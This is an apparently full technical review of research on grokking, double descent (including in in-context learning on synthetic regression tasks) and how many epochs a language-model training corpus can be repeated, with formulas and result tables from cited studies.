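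On text with a repeated pool, the quick heuristics would be common words and grammar. Test loss should fall early as the model learns them, rise as it memorizes the pool, and fall again if slower general patterns come to outweigh memorization. Test loss followed this course in Hernandez and colleagues' runs with 90% repeated data. But the account could fit the Shakespeare models equally well by assuming that their slow patterns were weak. It also doesn't specify how repetition affects the speed at which the model learns each pattern, so it can't predict which repeat count is worst.

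### Competition between circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training comes to prefer a general rule because weight decay favors efficient circuits. A circuit is an internal mechanism that produces the network's answers, and it is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights with each example added to the training set, but a circuit that implements a general rule does not. Above some critical dataset size, the general circuit is more efficient, and training gradually strengthens it in place of the memorizing one.

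This led to the untested prediction that a network that has already learned the general rule should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues tried this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero once the subset was below a critical size, and the strength of weight decay made almost no difference, as they had also predicted. The account is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect by itself.

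Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the account to networks of different sizes. On the same addition task, a network with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000 training examples to generalize almost perfectly, and one with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. The critical dataset size therefore falls as networks grow, while the number of random labels they can memorize rises. These two limits define four regimes.

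| Regime | Size of the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorize | It memorizes part of the data, then generalizes to some extent |
| Ungrokking | Below both limits | It memorizes everything and fails on new examples |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | It memorizes, then partly generalizes |
| Grokking | Above the critical size, but small enough to memorize | It memorizes, then generalizes almost perfectly |

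With a small training set, increasing the network's size takes it from progression through ungrokking to the last two regimes, which produces double descent. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy rose, dropped to zero at hidden sizes between 24 and 40, and rose again. With 3,000 examples accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or more it didn't dip at all. Huang and colleagues then predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip at 3,000 examples. When they changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113, accuracy fell to zero at a hidden size of 24.

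Huang and colleagues' final experiment is the closest to training on a repeated pool of data. They mixed 3,000 addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers, which a network can only memorize. With the subtraction problems included, networks had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalized on addition. Huang and colleagues suggest that only very large networks had capacity to spare. This seems unlikely, because doubling the random data barely changed the size required. In the smallest mixture, the answers contain only about 41,000 bits, which a network with 60,000 parameters could store even at Song and Ye's low estimate of capacity.

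Interference fits the evidence better. When Huang and colleagues gave each task its own part of the feed-forward layer, much smaller networks generalized. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar benefit on text with their network that sets neurons aside for memorization. When trained on repeated documents from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, their network closed at least half of the gap between training and validation loss and kept the benefit that repetition had for new stories.

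Neither result shows that ordinary training produces separate circuits. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced memorizing and generalizing circuits in language models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the generalizing ones appeared to be contained in the memorizing ones. If memorization builds on general skills in this way, it does not simply compete with generalization.

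For a repeated pool, the circuit account predicts harm when the pool is smaller than both the amount the model can memorize and the model's critical dataset size. Larger models can memorize larger pools, so repetition should harm them at lower repeat counts, as Hernandez and colleagues found. But larger models also have a smaller critical dataset size, so the trend should reverse beyond some model size. Experiments on models with up to 800 million parameters haven't shown this reversal. The account also doesn't explain why the harm fades when a tiny pool repeats thousands of times, unless the fresh text comes to dominate.

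### A race between two timescales

Song and Ye propose that a network memorizes first when memorizing is faster than generalizing. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible questions. For each model size, they measured how many epochs a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on new questions, and how long it took to fit random labels with the same information content.

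Small networks generalized without delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorize the training set. Grokking began at larger sizes, where networks memorized faster. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which memorization and generalization times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began, though it was typically about 48% higher. Using this crossing point along with storage capacity also gave better predictions than using storage capacity alone. This is evidence against Huang and colleagues' use of the capacity limit to mark where grokking starts.

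With P parameters and a dataset that would fill a fraction f of the network's capacity, the fitted times in epochs are

time to generalize ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

time to memorize ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5 f).

The constants in the second formula differ from the earlier ones because Song and Ye fitted it to a narrower range of f. For division modulo 113, a network with 120,000 parameters would take about 220 epochs to generalize and 3,700 to memorize. A network with 300,000 parameters would take about 79 epochs to generalize and 51 to memorize, so it would memorize first.

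A larger prime means a larger dataset, which takes longer to memorize. The formulas therefore predict that above p = 168, no network of any size will grok consistently (in all ten runs with different random seeds). When Song and Ye tested larger primes, they found no consistent grokking at 193, 197 or 199, but five cases across 173, 181 and 191. At 199, 30 of the 190 runs still generalized late, so grokking was rarer but still occurred. The predicted cutoff was approximate, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

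Song and Ye did not study text, but their memorization formula can be applied to a repeated pool of text. Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so a given pool took up a smaller share of a larger model's capacity. Under the formula, larger models should memorize the pool after fewer repeats, which fits the lower boundary of the harmful region.

The formula does worse on the compute-optimal runs of Chudnovsky and colleagues. In those runs the pool grew with the model, so at a given repeat count it filled about the same share of capacity at every size. Memorization should then take about the same number of repeats at every size, but the worst repeat count fell steeply as the models grew. Excluding the vocabulary tables from capacity would explain only part of that fall, so memorization time alone doesn't determine where the peak lies.

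### One fit or an average of many

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, attribute the peak to making predictions from a single set of weights, trained to fit the data as well as possible. A Bayesian predictor instead averages the predictions of many sets of weights, giving more influence to those that are more plausible given the data and a prior assumption. Near the interpolation threshold, a single fit may be confidently wrong where the average would remain uncertain.

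Their argument borrows from universal compression, the study of how to encode data efficiently without knowing its source. They prove that

excess test loss ≤ A + R + C + G.

A is the change in excess loss when we replace the true source with the closest one the network can represent. R is the unavoidable loss from not knowing which source produced the data. C is the extra loss from the chosen prior, and G is the extra loss from using a single fit instead of the Bayesian average. A larger class of models can't reduce R, so R can't cause the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that G causes much of the peak.

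They tested this with image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. In one experiment every label was random, so the correct answer was equal probability for all ten classes. A network can represent that answer, which makes A zero. At one width near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average test loss of 8.66 nats, while an approximate Bayesian average had a loss of 2.30, the same as uniform guessing. With 20% random labels, the Bayesian average again showed no pronounced peak.

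The large gap supports their explanation, but they did not measure R, C or the worst-case value of G that appears in the bound. Treating the measured gap as a lower limit on G also assumes that training samples the plausible weights perfectly, which real training only approximates. They tested image networks and random forests, but no language models.

The theory also assumes that training examples are independent, but copies of a document are not. A Bayesian predictor that counted 100 copies as 100 observations would give them too much weight as well. One could still test this account by training several language models on the same mixture with different random seeds and averaging their predicted probabilities. If the harm comes from relying on a single fit, averaging should help these models much more than it helps models trained only on fresh text. Averaging would change nothing in the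 regression with duplicated rows, because every learner there reaches the same solution.

### What separates the accounts

*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay. This model has no separate circuits that could compete, so grokking doesn't require competition between circuits, though competition may still cause it in transformers.

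Another result challenges the idea that grokking and double descent share a cause. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated the final layer of a network from the earlier layers. On arithmetic tasks, the earlier layers improved gradually, well before test accuracy rose, while updates to the final layer favored the training examples. This supports the idea of two speeds. But in an example of epoch-wise double descent with wrong labels, the earlier layers got worse as test accuracy fell. When Chou and colleagues removed the wrong labels, the earlier layers no longer got worse and the double descent disappeared. This is only one example, but it shows that a late improvement can have different causes.

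Researchers could try the same method on a language model damaged by repeated training data. If retraining only its final layer on fresh text restored most of the lost performance, the earlier layers would still contain the general patterns. If it didn't, memorization had probably damaged or displaced those patterns, as the superposition account predicts.

Evidence from text fits grokking poorly, because language models usually generalize before they memorize. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on characters from Wikipedia. Its losses on training and held-out text fell together, then diverged as the model began to copy training passages. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) does report a delayed, sharp improvement in language models after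 their training loss had converged. But a loss can converge far above zero, so convergence does not show that the models had memorized their data first.

Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother changes in language models. Modular addition has a memorizing solution and a general one, with nothing in between, so a model switches abruptly from the first to the second. Predicting text takes many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which a model probably learns at different speeds.

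## Does double descent occur in in-context learning?

Double descent occurs in in-context learning, at least in small transformers trained on synthetic regression problems. Test error can peak as the number of pretraining sequences grows. It can also peak as the number of examples in the prompt grows, while the model's weights stay fixed. The two peaks have different causes, and a model can show either one without the other. None of the studies described below found a peak in a language model trained on ordinary text.

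### The regression test

Ordinary text is a poor material for measuring in-context learning, because nobody can say how much a given prompt ought to help. Researchers often use linear regression instead, where they can calculate the best possible prediction. A prompt consists of pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of d random numbers, and

y = w · x + noise,

where w is a list of d hidden weights. The weights stay the same throughout one prompt and change in the next. After the pairs comes a new x, and the model has to predict its y. The model's own parameters don't change, so it has to work out w from the examples.

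Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer in this way, with d = 20 and no noise. They drew 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 steps, or 32 million in all. On new rules, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. Remembering rules from training can't explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million would have given an error of about 0.2.

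Below, n is the number of pretraining sequences, each a complete prompt with its answer, and k is the number of examples in one prompt.

### A peak at d² pretraining sequences

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) analyzed a single attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn match scores into proportions that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this step out, and the layer they studied also has no feed-forward block. After they dropped the parameters that contribute little or nothing to the answer, the layer does two things. It summarizes the prompt as

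s = (d ÷ k) × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_k x_k),

and then predicts

ŷ = the sum over all a and b of Γ_ab × x_a × s_b,

where x is the new input and Γ is a d-by-d table of adjustable numbers. (The table has one extra column, for the average of y².) With inputs of variance 1/d, the summary s is a rough estimate of the hidden weights w. A well-trained layer therefore has a Γ close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes its prediction roughly x · w.

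The prediction is linear in Γ, although it depends on the prompt in a complicated way. Each pretraining sequence supplies about d² known numbers, the products x_a × s_b, and one target, so pretraining the layer is an ordinary regression with about d² unknowns and n data points. The layer can fit every sequence exactly until n reaches about d². At that point it has to fit all the noise, like the polynomial with just enough coefficients. Lu and colleagues write τ for n ÷ d², so the peak is at τ = 1.

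With d = 20, the table holds 420 numbers, and the peak should come at about 400 sequences. For very long prompts, with a new rule in every sequence, Lu and colleagues derive a test error of

1 − τ + ρ ÷ (1 − τ) when τ is below 1, and

ρτ ÷ (τ − 1) when τ is above 1,

where ρ is the variance of the noise. Below the threshold, the term 1 − τ is the part of the rule that the layer has yet to learn, and it shrinks as n grows. The other term is the damage from fitted noise, and it grows without limit.

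Shorter prompts raise the peak, because s is then a less precise estimate of w and the imprecision acts as further noise. If every sequence has its own rule, the general formula keeps nearly the same shape, but the noise variance becomes

ρ + (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ + k ÷ d).

With ρ = 0.01 and 200 examples per prompt, this comes to about 0.10, ten times the real noise. The table shows both cases for d = 20. The formulas are exact only for very large d, so the values near the peak are approximate.

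| Pretraining sequences | τ | Test error, very long prompts | Test error, 200 examples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 360 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 396 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 440 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

This is sample-wise double descent in the strict sense, because the error falls both before and after the peak. A layer pretrained on 396 sequences of 200 examples has about ten times the error of always guessing zero, which would give 1.01.

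Stronger ridge regularization, which acts like weight decay, lowered the double descent peak in both the theory and simulations with d = 100.

### Does the threshold hold for fuller transformers?

Lu and colleagues also trained less simplified networks, including a linear attention layer with all its parameters, a softmax attention layer, and stacks of two or three blocks that combine softmax attention with feed-forward layers. They used 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, with as many examples per prompt as dimensions. Every architecture showed double descent as n grew.

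If the threshold scales as d², the fitted exponent should be 2. It was 1.87 for the full linear layer, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for the two-block and three-block networks. The full linear layer's peak was very close to n = d² in the larger dimensions.

The agreement is good but less informative than it looks. Each exponent comes from only a few dimensions. The width of every layer was also tied to d, so the number of parameters grew roughly as d² in all the networks. The experiments therefore can't separate the effects of task difficulty and model size. Testing networks of fixed width at several values of d would separate them.

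The training schedule matters more for language models. These networks were typically trained on the same sequences for 10,000 epochs. Lu and colleagues think the peak is unlikely to appear when every training sequence is new, and the argument from single-epoch pretraining leads to the same conclusion.

When Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on a fixed set of prompts, 100,000 distinct prompts were enough for some in-context learning, and with a million it performed nearly as well as the model trained on unlimited prompts. They reported no peak. Both prompt counts are far above d² = 400, but the d² rule can't be used to locate this model's threshold, because the model had 9.5 million parameters, more than 20,000 times as many as the simplified layer would have.

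### Few tasks and nonlinear rules

Real training data contain the same tasks repeatedly. To study this, Lu and colleagues drew the rules for all pretraining sequences from a limited set and compared the error on new rules with the error on rules from the set. With long prompts and plentiful pretraining, the gap between the two errors shrinks steadily as the number of distinct rules approaches d, and is zero from there on. For d = 20, about 20 distinct rules would be enough for the layer to learn a general method. A nonlinear transformer made a similar transition when the number of rules was somewhat smaller than the number of dimensions. The model changes from memorizing tasks to solving new ones, much as the toy networks changed from representing examples to representing features, but the gap between the errors has no peak.

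More training tasks can still raise the error if the test tasks differ from them. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) used training rules that relied heavily on some directions of the input and only slightly on others. Adding training rules lowered the error on test rules of the same kind. On test rules that matched the training rules poorly, the error could fall and then rise, or keep rising. With more training rules, the model probably learns more precisely which directions it can discount, and this raises the error when a test rule relies on those directions. This explanation doesn't involve crossing an interpolation threshold, so the rise is better described as the result of a mismatch between training and testing than as double descent.

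The theory also extends to rules of the form y = f(w · x) + noise, where f is a curve. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives that linear attention learns only the straight-line part of f, while the rest acts as noise. If f is the sine function, for example, a straight line accounts for about 85% of the variation in f, and the other 15% adds to the noise. Pretraining on more data or more varied tasks cannot remove this added noise.

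Some curves, such as squaring, have no straight-line part. If N is the average of y², the test error is then N ÷ (1 − τ) below the threshold and Nτ ÷ (τ − 1) above it. The error still grows without limit as τ approaches 1, but it rises from the first sequence, so there is no first descent. Past the threshold it falls, and with unlimited data it returns only to N, the error from always guessing zero.

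### As many examples as dimensions

Error can peak at a particular prompt length even if pretraining has no flaw, because the peak can come from the method the model applies to the examples. Least squares, the standard method, has such a peak. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If many sets of weights fit perfectly, the usual version picks the set with the smallest norm.

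When there are fewer examples than dimensions, choosing the smallest weights that fit the examples keeps the predictions small. The noise largely averages out once there are many more examples than dimensions. With exactly d examples, only one set of weights fits, and it fits the noise too. The example inputs usually vary very little along some direction, so fitting even a little noise requires a very large weight in that direction. The prediction for a new x with a typical component in that direction is then far off.

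If the hidden weights have variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², the average error on Garg and colleagues' scale is

1 − k ÷ d + (σ² ÷ d) × k ÷ (d − k − 1) when k is below d − 1, and

σ² ÷ (k − d − 1) when k is above d + 1.

For d = 20 and σ² = 1, the error of least squares falls to about 0.44 at 15 examples, then climbs back to 1 at 18, which is no better than guessing zero. The average error is infinite from 19 to 21 examples, returns to 1 at 22, and falls to 0.05 by 40. Without noise (σ² = 0), the error falls to zero at 20 examples.

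The peak lies at k = d for plain least squares on data of this sort, but not for every regression. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) gives two examples where the peak occurs when there are more data points than dimensions.

Linear attention adds up the products of x and y instead of solving for the weights in this way, so it never has to divide by a small variation in the inputs. After unlimited pretraining on varied rules, its error is ρ + (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ + k ÷ d), where ρ is the noise variance given earlier. This error falls smoothly as the prompt gets longer, so it can peak at d² pretraining sequences without also peaking at d examples in the prompt.

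Lu and colleagues found that longer sequences sometimes raised the error when pretraining was limited. The error grew without bound if there were too few pretraining rules and training used no regularization. However, they changed the prompt length in pretraining and testing together, and they regard the unbounded growth as a peculiarity of the unregularized case.

### Transformers given noisy examples

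Garg and colleagues tested whether a trained transformer overfits its prompt as least squares does. They trained the model only on prompts without noise, then added noise of variance 1 to every y in the test prompts. The model's error curve showed double descent. It closely followed the least-squares curve except when the number of examples was close to 20.

The model trained on new prompts at every step, so it never fitted a fixed dataset, and its weights did not change during the test. The peak therefore came from the procedure it had learned. Garg and colleagues note that ridge regression would have been the best method for noisy prompts, but training on clean prompts did not favor learning it.

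Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, put noise into the training prompts as well. Their transformers worked with eight-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt. If the hidden weights have variance v, the best possible method minimizes

(sum of squared errors on the examples) + (σ² ÷ v) × (sum of squared weights).

This is ridge regression with a penalty of σ² ÷ v. At every noise level tested, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with this penalty. With no noise, they matched least squares. The transformers had learned from the noise in their training data how strongly to regularize.

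If this holds at all prompt lengths, it determines how large the peak should be. The table applies it to Garg and colleagues' test, with 20 dimensions and noise of variance 1 in the test prompts. The ridge values are large-dimension approximations.

| Examples in the prompt | Trained without noise (least squares) | Trained with noise variance 0.1 (penalty 0.1) | Trained with noise variance 1 (penalty 1) |
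|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 20 | Infinite | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the training and test prompts are equally noisy, the error falls at every step, with no peak. Training with a tenth of the test noise reduces the peak to a plateau. With a hundredth, the error would still peak at about 1.1. The prompt-length peak should therefore appear only when the test prompts are much noisier than the training prompts.

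This is still a prediction. Akyürek and colleagues compared the transformer's answers with those of other methods, and their noise experiments averaged over prompts with fewer than eight examples. They did not plot test error across the threshold.

A small model may also avoid the peak because it can't carry out least squares accurately. In the same study, transformers trained on clean prompts matched least squares when they had eight or more layers, but those with two to four layers were closer to ridge regression. A single-layer transformer was closest to one step of gradient descent, although the match was poor.

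Deep transformers approach the least-squares answer layer by layer, which suggests why depth should matter. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a separate readout for each layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. The predictions improved from layer to layer much as they do in the iterative Newton method, which refines an estimate of a matrix inverse. Each middle layer improved them about as much as three Newton iterations. When stopped early, this method gives little weight to directions in which the inputs hardly vary, which are the directions that cause the peak. Readouts from the middle layers of Garg and colleagues' model should therefore show a lower peak than the final layer. Fu and colleagues worked mostly with clean data, so their main results don't test this.

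### Language models trained on text

All the peaks described above occurred on synthetic regression tasks, in transformers trained only on regression prompts. The scaling studies in which Jeffares and van der Schaar note the absence of double descent don't show whether it occurs in language models' in-context learning, because they concern pretraining rather than the number of examples in a prompt. The original work on GPT-3, as Lu and colleagues summarize it, found that in-context learning improved greatly with more examples. There could still be a narrow peak in error within that overall improvement.

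There are good reasons to expect no peak in ordinary use. Text is full of errors, exceptions and ambiguous examples, so a language model is trained on noisy prompts from the start, and by Akyürek and colleagues' result it should learn not to fit the examples exactly. Training also teaches it which tasks are likely. Three pairs of French and English words are enough for it to identify translation as the task, without estimating a list of unknown weights. Such a task therefore has no obvious equivalent of d, the number of examples at which a peak would occur.

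Garg and colleagues also cite experiments in which in-context learning worked even when the answers in the prompt were random. A model whose output depends little on those answers can't overfit them. Repeated pretraining data can weaken in-context learning by damaging the model's ability to copy, but that is a separate effect.

The comparison with regression may be wrong for language models. Fu and colleagues cite one study that found these models learn from a prompt much as they do from fine-tuning by gradient descent, and another that argues they do not.

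Numerical prompts offer the best chance of finding a peak. GPT-3 was reasonably accurate on small tables of data and on problems with one or two input variables, according to work that Garg and colleagues cite. With only one or two variables, the threshold would come after one or two examples, when error could be high simply because the model has seen too few examples to learn the task. Prompts with ten or twenty variables and noisy answers would be a better test. If a language model's error peaked near ten examples with ten variables and near twenty with twenty, the obvious explanation would be that the model was overfitting the prompt.

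## How often can a whole training corpus be repeated?

Developers can usually repeat a whole training corpus about four times with little harm. Further passes help less and less and eventually raise test loss. The rise can begin after as few as three epochs or not appear within 64, depending mainly on the model's size relative to its corpus and on how strongly training discourages overfitting. Most studies find only overfitting after the rise, but they stop too soon to rule out a second descent, and the study with the longest runs did record one.

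### The value of a repeated token

Muennighoff and colleagues gave the standard account in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the C4 web corpus. Within each run, they used every document equally often and reshuffled the order each epoch. They avoided early stopping to see how far overfitting would go.

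Some experiments held the model and the number of training tokens fixed and varied only how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. In models with 4.2 billion parameters, repeating the data for up to about four epochs made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

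To describe how repeated text loses its value, they converted it into an equivalent amount of fresh text. With U unique tokens and R epochs,

equivalent fresh tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1) ÷ R*))].

The constant R* sets how quickly the value of each repeated pass falls, and they estimated it at about 15. Each repeated pass is then worth about a fifteenth less than the one before. No number of passes can be worth more than 16 times the unique text. The table shows the results for a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

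| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last epoch, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 97% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 85% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,048 billion | 38% |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,489 billion | 8% |

Training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on fresh data with 7% fewer tokens in total. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 7% less data raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats, which is why four epochs seem almost as good as fresh data.

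### What the formula leaves out

The loss predicted by the formula levels off with more epochs and never rises, but measured loss does rise. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that their law badly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs. They expected suitable regularization to prevent the rise. Chai and Xiong cite *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, from the same year, as evidence that larger models degrade more when trained repeatedly on the same text.

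A different constant would not fix the problem. If a repeated token is worth between nothing and a full fresh token, a model that makes many passes can never end up worse than one that makes a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong compared 80 repeated runs with their single-pass counterparts, and 21 of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss. Most of those 21 had made 16 passes with a small training budget for the size of the model.

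They also measured the value of repetition without fitting a law to the repeated runs. For each model size, they plotted loss against the amount of fresh text, then read off how much fresh text would match a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half at about

2.7 × (D ÷ N)^0.24 epochs,

where D is the total number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. This comes to four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Under the 2023 formula, the average would reach one half only at about 25 epochs, whatever the model. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which may explain part of the gap, but their result still shows that no single constant describes how fast repeated text loses value.

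### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, took a different approach. They counted every repeated token at full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting. To measure it, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to single-epoch runs, used it to predict the loss of repeated runs as if all the text were new, and treated the gap as the cost of repetition. Their models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, with up to 16 epochs. With standard weight decay, the fit gave

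penalty = 3.27 × 10⁻⁷ × (R − 1)^1.675 × (N ÷ U^0.6355)^1.345.

Doubling the number of extra epochs multiplies the penalty by about 3.2. Doubling the model's size multiplies it by about 2.5, and doubling the amount of unique text divides it by about 1.8. The full law explained over 99% of the variation in loss among repeated runs, while the 2023 formula, refitted to the same data, explained 58%.

The table applies the law to 200 million unique tokens.

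| Epochs | Penalty, 250 million parameters | Loss, 250 million parameters | Penalty, 500 million parameters | Loss, 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 0.01 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 0.08 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 0.34 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 1.23 | 4.03 |

Repetition helps at first, with four epochs lowering the smaller model's loss by about 0.6 nats compared with one. The smaller model reaches its lowest loss at about eight epochs and the larger one at about five, and those two losses are almost the same. After 16 epochs, the larger model's loss is higher than it was after one.

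The exponents are less certain than the general shape. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their penalty to the 2023 runs, it grew almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs, with an exponent of 1.04 instead of 1.675. Chai and Xiong found something similar. In their runs, the extra loss compared with fresh text was

0.0203 × [(R − 1) × N ÷ U]^1.07 bits per byte.

In all three sets of runs, the penalty rises with epochs and model size and falls with the amount of unique text. The results differ on whether each extra epoch does much more damage than the last.

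### Larger models or more epochs?

A developer with spare compute and a fixed corpus can train a larger model or make more passes over it. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend doing both, but increasing the number of epochs somewhat faster than model size. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend larger models and fewer epochs at high compute.

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to a step in the 2023 analysis. Muennighoff and colleagues had based their law on a Chinchilla formula fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch results. Refitting the formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs raised this to 99%. The correction for oversized models then almost disappeared, and the advice reversed. This is a convincing criticism of the formula, but a direct test also supports the 2023 study. With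 25 billion unique tokens, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggested, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss at the same compute.

Lovelace and colleagues also tested the laws directly, with 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Following the Chinchilla formula, they trained a model with 700 million parameters for ten epochs and got a perplexity of 20.4. Following the 2023 law, they trained one with 950 million parameters for seven epochs and got 19.3. Following their own law, they trained one with 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs and got 17.7. They used the same learning rate for every model size, which may have favored some sizes over others.

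This advice is about how to use a given amount of compute, and using more may not be worthwhile. With 250 million unique tokens and standard weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations changed the recommendation from 700 million parameters and five epochs to 3 billion parameters and two epochs. Perplexity worsened slightly, from 22.9 to 23.1.

Chai and Xiong also found that loss stops improving after five or six epochs for corpora of 0.5 to 1.5 billion tokens. Up to that limit, their fitted law implies that model size and epochs should grow at about the same rate. A developer who ignored the harm from repetition when choosing between them would raise loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte, so the disagreement over allocation matters mainly to developers who train beyond the limit.

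The recommended number of epochs also depends on whether the corpus grows with the model. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. For the five largest models, the table shows the epoch count with the lowest test loss and the count calculated from Lovelace and colleagues' law. It also compares the information in the corpus with each model's capacity, using the earlier estimates of 2.9 unpredictable bits per token and 3.6 bits of storage per parameter.

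| Parameters | Data ÷ capacity | Best epoch count, measured | Best epoch count, from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 6.3 | 15.3 | 16 |
| 252 million | 3.2 | 7.9 | 11 |
| 511 million | 1.6 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2 billion | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3 |

The agreement is good, considering that the two studies used different text, optimizers and weight decay, and that the repeated-data runs behind the law used models with at most 500 million parameters. As in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models overfitted even when they were much too small to store the corpus. The smallest model listed could store only about a sixth of the text, but its loss began to rise after about 15 epochs. Three smaller models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise even after 64 epochs.

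When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best epoch count hardly changed. On web text, it stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5. A developer can therefore reuse an epoch count for a larger model more safely if the amount of unique text grows too.

### Ways to tolerate more repetition

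Stronger weight decay is the best-tested remedy. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss. Even when they tuned the epoch count and learning rate for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

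They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion, about 30 times the usual setting. Loss now fell steadily with model size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02,

where N is in billions. The best loss with ordinary weight decay was 3.75. Even so, the tuned models trained for only 8 to 16 epochs. Strong weight decay made large models useful on a small corpus, but it didn't make unlimited repetition useful.

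Lovelace and colleagues measured the trade-off and simplified the penalty to P × (R − 1) × N ÷ U, so that one number, P, describes how much repetition hurts in a given training setup.

| Weight decay | P | Fitted loss floor, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, while switching to a more heavily filtered corpus changed it by only 5%. But stronger weight decay raised the loss of models trained for one epoch at every compute budget, so it helps only when data are scarce and compute is plentiful. With 100 million unique tokens, 1.0 became the best setting at about 10¹⁸ operations. With 400 million, it took more than ten times as much compute for 1.0 to become the best setting.

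These weight decay values don't transfer directly between studies, because the usual optimizer multiplies weight decay by the learning rate. Kim and colleagues used learning rates 5 to 15 times higher than Lovelace and colleagues did.

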